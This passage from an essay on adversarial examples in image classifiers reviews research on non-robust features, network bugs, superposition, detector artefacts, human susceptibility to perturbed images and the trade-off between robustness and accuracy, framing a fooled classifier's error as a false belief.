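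In the random-target version, some of the new network's accuracy might still come from faint traces of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature's average agreement with the new labels exactly 0. The attacker then shifts the feature in every image by 0.1 towards the new label, which raises the average agreement to 0.1. This agreement is weak but consistent, so a network could learn from it that high values mean "cat".

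The fixed-target version closes this loophole. Each class has a single wrong target, so every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". A cat's feature value falls from 1 to 0.9, but its label is now −1, so the average agreement between feature and label is −0.9. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every cat a dog on normal photographs. To do well on them, it has to learn from the perturbation, which conflicts with the visible animal.

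Ilyas and colleagues' network still got 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network got only 16.2% when scored against the shifted labels, so it had learned much more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. Ilyas and colleagues also built a fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose features are hard to reverse with small changes. Training on that set gave the opposite result, with 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

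Other researchers have since repeated both versions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a low-resolution version of the nine-class set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Random target | Fixed target | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 10% |
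| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% | 11% |
| Springer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 21.9% | 10% |
| Springer and colleagues, ImageNet-9 | 49.2% | 38.3% | 11% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% | 10% |

Accuracy is above chance every time, but on CIFAR-10 the fixed-target accuracy varies by a factor of two, so I would not rely much on any single number to measure how much information the perturbations carry.

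The effect also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five datasets. Networks trained only on the perturbations reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

### Why attacks transfer between models

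Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation often fools several networks. That makes sense if perturbations imitate patterns that belong to the data. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same useful patterns, so a perturbation that imitates those patterns can fool both.

The account also predicts that a model's adversarial examples should transfer better to network designs that more readily learn its non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on a fixed-target set made from a ResNet-50. When a design learned more from this set, as measured on normal test photographs, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples also fooled normally trained networks of that design more often. A new network learns almost nothing from perturbations that researchers build not to transfer.

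If attacks transfer because networks share features, they should transfer poorly between networks that rely on different ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports this pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. Attacks computed on an ordinary version of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, had almost no effect on systems with adversarially trained encoders. Attacks computed on one adversarially trained encoder worked better on the others.

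Springer and colleagues found that attacks built on robust classifiers transfer better to other networks than attacks built on ordinary ones. Their explanation is that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, so altering the larger pattern disturbs the small pieces that other networks rely on.

They tested this idea on the networks trained on apparently mislabelled images. These networks should have learned only non-robust features, while the test images were robustified so that only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On ImageNet-9, the fixed-target network got between 21.8% and 24.4% right on images rebuilt from robust networks, when guessing would have given 11.1%. On CIFAR-10 it got only 11.1% to 14.3%, when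 guessing would have given 10%. So at least some of what the perturbation adds seems to come from real parts of the object, though the CIFAR-10 result is weak.

### A sound inference from forged evidence

A clerk who has handled thousands of genuine notes learns that a certain watermark goes with real money, so when someone prints that watermark on a fake, the clerk accepts it. The clerk's conclusion is false, but the inference was good. The clerk also consistently wants real money rather than fake, and wanting it more would not help the clerk spot the forgery.

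An ordinary classifier under attack is in much the same position. A faint pattern correlates with trucks in both the training photographs and unseen test photographs. An attacker adds the pattern to a picture of a dog, and the network gives "truck" a high probability. The added pattern changes the network's credence and involves no preference. The attacker knows what he added, and the network lacks that information, so by the informed-attacker test this is a false belief.

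Misperception requires that a better credence was available from the same evidence, and here one was. An adversarially trained network classifies 70.90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of length 0.5, using pixels alone, so the picture still contains enough evidence of the dog. The ordinary network had not been trained on images in which the faint pattern did not match the object. Its error is therefore a misperception, although its inference was reasonable given its training.

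"Reliable" here means reliable on average. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. With one common design, the ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of the images, and the robust network alone was right on 4.28%. The researchers argue that in many of the images only the robust network got right, naturally occurring non-robust patterns point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of these images right.

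I find the broad point convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of these images may lie close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any change would alter the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group and new ones replaced them, which also fits this explanation. Either way, a cue can mislead in some cases and still be good evidence.

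How well non-robust features predict labels also depends on how closely the test images resemble the training images. When Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on medical images damaged by noise, blur, compression and the like, the networks trained only on non-robust features did little better than guessing on most of the sets.

### Do the features carry over to other learning tasks?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that predicting labels is too easy a test of whether a pattern is informative. If someone tampers with training data by stamping a meaningless mark on every picture of a truck, a classifier will learn that the mark means "truck". Li and colleagues propose that a truly useful feature should also help in other kinds of learning.

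They tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they put a linear classifier on top of the network and measured its accuracy on normal test images. They divided this by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original photographs, and took the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised learning.

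On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network's features scored 0.791, and those rebuilt from an ordinary network's features scored 0.307. Non-robust features worked well for a network trained with labels and badly for networks trained without them. The reverse held for non-robust features that Li and colleagues extracted from a contrastive network. Training on them gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.71% with supervised learning.

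Attacks hardly transferred between the methods either, even when the networks had the same design. In one test on CIFAR-10, a classifier got 78.51% of unaltered images right and 70.31% right after an attack aimed at the contrastive objective. A direct attack on its labels reduced its accuracy to 0.78%. The separation is not absolute, though, because a simplified attack that just pushed the network's internal features away from their original values reduced accuracy to 33.20%.

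Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of learning. I think that description is right, but it weakens the forgery account less than their title suggests. Evidence can be excellent for one task and useless for another, as a watermark shows that a banknote is genuine but doesn't help someone redraw the missing half of the portrait. The classifier's task is to predict labels, and non-robust features do predict the labels of unaltered photographs. A mark stamped on the training pictures would not, because normal test pictures don't carry it.

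Another, more mundane reason to expect low scores is that the informative part of each image in the non-robust set is faint, while most of what is visible comes from a randomly chosen photograph. A method that never sees labels will mostly learn to represent the visible content, because nothing in its training rewards it for keeping the faint part. The information could be present in the images and still not reach the linear classifier at the end.

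The objection is more convincing against the stronger claim that the network learns what a truck is from these features. If it did, one would expect the features to help it fill in the hidden part of a truck. A classifier can have good evidence for the label "truck" while understanding very little about trucks, and to that extent Goodfellow and colleagues' complaint about concepts still holds.

Li and colleagues also criticize the evidence from the robustified images. They used AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, to retest networks trained on these images, and found a robust accuracy of 12.37% when every pixel value could change by up to 4/255. With contrastive learning, robust accuracy was as low as 0.23%. They infer that robust features alone don't make a robust model, and that some of the vulnerability must lie in the model itself.

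Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of perturbation set. A change of 4/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 0.87, well above the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. At 0.5, Li and colleagues report 18.93%, close to the original 21.85%, though both are far below the 70.90% that adversarial training achieves.

Crawford and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap, which was even larger in their own replication. Robust accuracy under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network and 2.0% for a network trained on robustified images. To see what successful attacks exploited, they trained four more copies of the second network from different random starting points. If an attack exploits a quirk of one network, the copies' average output should barely change. In more than 90% of successful attacks at that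 limit, it changed by at least a tenth of the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. This suggests that the attacks exploited patterns in the data that all the copies had learned.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robustified images still contain non-robust features. As a check, they rebuilt the images again from the features of the network trained on robustified images, and the results looked much like images rebuilt from an ordinary network. A robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones, much as Springer and colleagues suggested, and ordinary training can pick out the non-robust ones. On this view, the weak robustness reflects the difficulty of removing non-robust features from a training set and is no reason to look for a further fault in the model. Crawford and colleagues did not rerun the experiments on learning without labels, so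 their reply does not address that half of the challenge.

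## Checking for faults in the model: bugs, superposition and artefacts

Several rivals to the non-robust-features account trace an attacked classifier's error to the network itself. They make the classifier look less like a clerk fooled by a forged watermark and more like one who accepts a forgery because a smudge happens to confuse him. The two clerks are equally wrong about the note, but only the first made a sensible inference.

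### Perturbations that teach another network nothing

An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class and is likely to pick up real features of that class on the way. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that makes a network call a dog a plane may turn the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for attacks that avoid this. He trained ten more networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, each from a different random starting point. He then searched for a change that fooled the original network $f$ while the others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, kept giving the correct label $y$:

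$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $t$ is the target label, and $x'$ must stay within the usual distance of the original picture. Adding blue would lower the first term but raise the second, because it would push the other ten networks towards "plane" too.

When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, the attack fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. It transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

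Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target version of the experiment with apparently mislabelled images. A network trained on ordinary perturbations got 23.7% of normal test photographs right, while one trained on the new perturbations got 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The new perturbations contained nothing that a new network could use, and the second network learned instead from the visible objects, whose labels were all one class off. It scored 75.9% against the shifted labels.

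Such faults can also arise where the data contains no fragile pattern to learn. In a toy task of Nakkiran's, every image is all white (1) or all black (−1) apart from faint noise, and about one training label in ten is wrong. A simple rule classifies these images correctly even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. But after a network trained on 10,000 of them until it matched 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the damage came from memorising the wrong labels later in training.

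Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some do, and fixing bugs will not remove those. They also pointed out that, as their account of transfer would predict, the new perturbations do not transfer to other models, and training on them does not help a model classify ordinary images.

The reply is fair, but these examples still need a different diagnosis. The ten other networks had the same training photographs and the same altered picture, and they still answered "dog". The original network's credence was therefore both false and unwarranted, meaning that neither the training data nor the picture gave good reason for it.

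### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to find these examples, which might suggest that bugs are a curiosity. Crawford and colleagues show that weak attacks find them without any such help. They use the same check with four retrained copies that they applied to the network trained on robustified images. If $\tilde f$ is the copies' average output, $x$ the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, each successful attack gets the score

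$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{typical } JS \text{ between ordinary images of the two classes}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score near 0 suggests a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
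| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest limit look like bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. Bugs seem to need smaller changes than features, so they matter most when the attacker can make only small changes. The cut-off of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary. At a stricter 0.01, the share of successful attacks that look like bugs at the smallest limit falls to 23.1%, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features. The figures for adversarial training are shares of far fewer successful attacks, since that network still classified 78.8% of images correctly at 5/255, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one.

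Perturbations that exploit bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues took pictures perturbed by Nakkiran's method and applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in the network's training. About 86% of the pictures returned to their correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label after the same changes.

Bugs seem to occupy narrow pockets, where a slight random shift of the picture undoes the attack, so Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters change a little. It removed many of the bugs and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the change needed to manipulate data features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, as in an ordinary network, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. At 8/255 the sharpness-aware network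 classified fewer than 1% of images correctly. This supports the reply by Ilyas and colleagues, since removing many of the bugs left the larger weakness in place.

However, the measure counts anything that fools all the copies as a feature of the data, even though copies with the same design and training could share a fault.

### Superposition: storing more features than there is room for

One candidate for a shared fault is superposition. Here, a "feature" is a property that a network represents internally, such as the presence of fur. A layer of a network describes its input with a list of numbers, and we can picture each feature as a direction in a space with one dimension per number. If there are at least as many dimensions as features, the directions can all be at right angles, so that the features do not affect each other, but often there are fewer dimensions than features. The classifier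 ResNet-18, for example, has to tell 1,000 classes apart from a layer of 512 numbers. In superposition, the network fits in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this overlap might help to explain adversarial examples.

Suppose a network stores evidence for "cat", "dog" and "truck" in two dimensions:

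$$v_{cat} = (1,\, 0), \qquad v_{dog} = (0,\, 1), \qquad v_{truck} = (0.6,\, 0.8)$$

All three directions have length 1. The dot product of two such directions measures their overlap, which here is 0 for cat and dog, 0.6 for cat and truck, and 0.8 for dog and truck. If $a_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the picture, the network's reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

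The sum is interference from the other features. The network names whichever class has the highest reading.

| In the picture | Cat reading | Dog reading | Truck reading | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Cat |
| Dog, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Dog |
| Truck, 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Truck |
| Dog, 1, and cat, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.04 | Truck |

The network is right whenever a picture contains only a cat, a dog or a truck. But if an attacker adds weak evidence of a cat to a picture of a dog, the network answers "truck", even though the picture contains no evidence of a truck. With three dimensions and the directions at right angles, the readings would be 0.4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and the network would still answer "dog".

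The geometry also determines the attacker's best move. To raise the truck reading relative to the dog reading, he should change each feature in proportion to its dot product with $v_{truck} - v_{dog} = (0.6,\, -0.2)$, which is 0.6 for cat, −0.2 for dog and 0.2 for truck. He should therefore add three times as much cat as truck. In the network with right angles, adding cat would have no effect. He could only remove dog and add truck, and the answer would not change until the picture really contained more truck than dog.

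A change of 0.4 is large, but real networks have many more features that an attacker can exploit. If 100 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1, raising each by only 0.02 adds 0.2 to the truck reading. Goodfellow and colleagues give a similar calculation for pixels. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the interference usually stays small.

### What happens when researchers change the amount of superposition

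Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on a task with a known right answer. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct class after every attack and exclude any change that had altered it. The network compressed the evidence through a narrow layer before classifying the input.

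A standard attack changed inputs in nearly the same direction as the best change according to the geometry. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. At a fixed layer width, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew.

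Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer. When Stevinson and colleagues varied the inputs independently, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on another network. When they made the classes occur together in a regular pattern, separately trained networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Separately trained networks can therefore share a fault, and Crawford and colleagues' measure would count an attack that exploits it as a data feature, even though the correct class had not changed.

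The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of networks trained on photographs and checked whether the overlaps in that layer predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised "ship" and lowered "horse". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10. Both correlations come from successful attacks, so attacks still succeeded when overlap in that layer explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

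Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when each feature appears more rarely, so they could adjust the amount by changing the data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. They also tested whether making the networks more robust would reduce superposition. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

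Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis studied it indirectly in ResNet18 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers exploit many overlaps at once.

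These results fit the theory, but they would also fit if non-robust features caused most of the vulnerability. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns. The network would then have fewer features to store, so the reduction in superposition could be a by-product of robustness. The toy experiments rule this out for toy networks because they controlled superposition directly. The question is still open for real classifiers, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

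They also reinterpret the experiment with apparently mislabelled images. On their account, a perturbation towards "truck" activates a mixture of useful features that overlap with "truck", and a new network can learn something from that mixture. If so, successful retraining doesn't show whether the perturbation resembles a truck in any way or only makes the original network classify the image as a truck through other features.

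A mistaken belief caused by superposition can be partly warranted. In the worked example, the picture contained a dog, a little cat and no truck, so the evidence did not support "truck". But compressing the features was a reasonable use of limited space, and it gave the right answer for every picture with a single object. The truck reading is still a false belief, because resetting it from 1.04 to 0 restores the answer "dog" without any change to the network's preferences.

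### Artefacts of the detector

One proposal from the philosophy of science is that some of the patterns classifiers use are artefacts. An artefact is a repeatable pattern that arises from the way an instrument interacts with the world. In lens flare, for example, the same lamp and lens produce a bright disc in the photograph every time, although there is no disc in the scene.

Artefacts can be informative. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the approximation overshoots the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is a reliable guide to where the jump is, but not to the signal's height there. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats, but it would be a bad basis for setting a pacemaker's voltage.

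On this view, whether one may rely on a pattern depends on its source and intended use. For example, someone who knows that a siren sounds higher when the ambulance is approaching can use the pitch to work out the ambulance's speed, while someone who doesn't know this may conclude that the siren itself has changed. Researchers still lack this kind of knowledge about most non-robust features. They know that the patterns predict labels on ordinary photographs, but they often don't know why, or when the prediction will fail.

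One way to check whether a pattern is an artefact is to study the same data with very different methods. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust features rarely carry over between kinds of learning is therefore some evidence that these features are artefacts. It is not conclusive, because most methods can miss a real pattern. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that people cannot.

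A classifier misled by an artefact has a false belief, and how justified that belief is depends on how well anyone has checked the instrument. The classifier cannot do this itself, but an engineer can find out, for example, which cameras or image formats produce the artefact.

### Are people fooled too?

Human vision also has artefacts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. People who measure the lines learn that they are equal but still see them as unequal.

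It is harder to establish whether adversarial images affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, blurred the input to ten networks to imitate the human eye, and built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They showed pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down, so the loss of image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in mistakes for this design at 4 to 9 percentage points.

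In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's target class more than half the time. But with unlimited time, people generally identified the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may correct the first impression, or that people have other weaknesses that attacks built on these networks do not exploit.

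Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, each altered towards a different class, and asked which looked more like one of those classes, such as a cat. When pixel values could change by only 2 out of 255, people picked the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is statistically reliable but small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Even when pixel values could change by 16, people made few mistakes naming the object in a single picture.

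The strongest claims of agreement between people and machines have not held up well. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label adversarial images, many of which look like abstract patterns or television static. In one experiment, about 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. Participants had chosen one of 48 labels for each of 48 images, and choosing the machine's label twice was enough to count as agreement. About 45% of participants would have met that criterion without seeing the images. On average, participants chose the machine's label for about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance.

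In Dujmović and colleagues' own experiments, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong answers were random. This fell to 28.5%, with chance at 25%, when the wrong answers shared obvious visual features with the image, such as an orange curve that could be a volcano or a table lamp. People seem to have been making educated guesses from colour and shape. This criticism applies mainly to the abstract images, and they accept that perturbed photographs have a small but real effect on people.

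Perturbations can affect people strongly if they come from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs, then showed them to people for a fifth of a second. About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original object. When the photographs were altered to look like a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. These changes were ten times as large as those used in the adversarial training, but still small compared with the difference between two typical photographs.

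The people in this experiment may not have been wrong. Elsayed and colleagues define a mistake as an answer that differs from the original picture's label, and they rely on unhurried viewers to confirm that the object hasn't changed. If an altered picture of a dog looks like a bird to nearly everyone, viewers can no longer confirm this, and one could equally say that the picture now shows a bird. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls for the same definition of an adversarial example for people and machines, and warns against counting images that are merely hard to recognise.

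### Seeing without believing

People in these experiments could notice that one omelette looked slightly more like a cat without believing that either was a cat. Their judgement can draw on more than that impression, including a second look or the knowledge that someone is altering the pictures.

A bare classifier has nothing like this. Its final probabilities follow from the activity of its inner layers by a fixed calculation, so even if we call that activity an impression and the probabilities a judgement, the classifier can't gather more evidence to check the first before producing the second. Whatever uses its output, such as the program that buys spare parts, treats 0.95 as the probability that the part is genuine. The output therefore plays the role of a belief in the decision, even if "belief" overstates what the network has.

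Engineers can build some of this gap into a system by having it classify several random crops of each picture and withhold its answer when the results differ. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that this would expose most bugs, at least until an attacker took the check into account. It would do little against ordinary adversarial examples, which mostly still fool the model after cropping, just as looking again at the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't make them look equal. To detect these examples, the system needs evidence from another source.

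Under all of these explanations, both tests still indicate a false belief rather than inconsistent preferences. The explanations differ on whether that belief was warranted, which affects what an engineer should do about it. She can remove a bug without losing any useful evidence, but she loses some if she makes the network ignore a pattern that really does predict the label.

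## Weighing robustness against accuracy

Adversarial training made Ilyas and colleagues' network robust but lowered its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points. Whether better methods could avoid this loss matters for diagnosing adversarial failures as well as for engineering. If no classifier can be both accurate and robust, an accurate one that fails under attack may have had no better credence available, and its failure would then be bad luck rather than misperception.

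### A task in which no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task where the conflict is provable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each carry a trace of it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

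Suppose there are 900 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$. Zero is three standard deviations from that mean, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.2, they can move each weak feature's mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. They can't flip the strong feature's sign, because the shift only moves it from 1 to 0.8.

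A classifier could try to combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that this doesn't help much. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To see why, take $p = 0.95$ and call an input "mixed" if its strong feature points to one class and its weak features come from the other. Among unaltered inputs, 5% are mixed, and their weak features indicate the correct class. Under attack, 95% are mixed, and their strong feature indicates the correct class. The classifier can't distinguish altered mixed inputs from unaltered ones because they look exactly alike.

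With $\delta = 0.01$, the classifier may get at most 1% of unaltered inputs wrong, equal in number to a fifth of the mixed inputs. It can therefore follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of mixed inputs, so under attack it gets at most a fifth of 95% of inputs right, or 19%. The other 5% of attacked inputs can't raise this limit, because all their features point to the wrong class and a classifier that got them right would make far more mistakes on unaltered data.

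A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 96% lowers the limit on robust accuracy from 95% to 76%, and at 100% standard accuracy the limit is zero. More data would not raise these limits, since the theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the distributions exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also show that a classifier's standard and robust accuracy depend on its training objective. With slightly stronger weak features, a standard linear method classifies over 99% of unaltered inputs correctly but under 1% of attacked ones, while the adversarial version of the same method has an accuracy of $p$ on both.

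In this task, then, the accurate classifier doesn't misperceive anything when it fails. Nothing in a mixed input shows that someone has altered it, and relying on the weak features is the right policy unless attacks are common. Similarly, Betty was right to have a credence of 0.5 in heads, even though she lost her 50 pence.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

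$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

Natural error, $R_{nat}$, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error, $R_{bdy}$, is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change could push across its decision boundary.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives the example of a line from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100%, because an attacker who can move any point by $\epsilon$ can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Its robust error, which is the sum of the two, is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the first classifier.

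The example is a little unfair to the better classifier, because it breaks the usual assumption that allowed changes don't affect the correct label. When the attacker moves a point into the next stripe, the other label becomes correct.

The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, TRADES, has a term for each kind of error. If the sign of the score $f(X)$ is the classifier's answer and $\phi$ is a loss that is high for negative numbers, TRADES minimises

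$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $X'$ ranges over the allowed alterations of $X$. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second doesn't mention the true label at all. It penalises a classifier whose answer changes when the input changes slightly, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The designer chooses $\lambda$. In the stripes example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that knows the stripes and a very small one to the classifier that never changes its answer.

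Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried several settings on photographs. On Restricted ImageNet, giving the second term six times as much weight lowered standard accuracy from 92.27% to 88.92% and raised robust accuracy from 79.90% to 82.13%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered standard accuracy by only half a point and raised robust accuracy by about five points. The amount of standard accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained therefore depends heavily on the data.

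### Do real images force the trade-off?

Yang and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict. They measured the smallest distance between training images from different classes, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, while attackers in standard tests can change each value by at most 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094 after excluding three faulty images.

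If every two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than $r$. Such a change leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes. The classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues overlap because they follow normal distributions, which have endless tails, so they lack this separation.

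The argument has some gaps. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in a dataset, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on every possible image. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the work, objected that most real-world data are not curated and their classes are not well separated. Classes that are far apart in a clean benchmark could be much closer together in a hospital's archive.

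Some evidence also suggests that the usual attacks sometimes change what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network and showed them to people. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, even in people's judgment. The nearest-class classifier would still call such a picture a horse, so it would score perfectly on the benchmark even though people would disagree with it.

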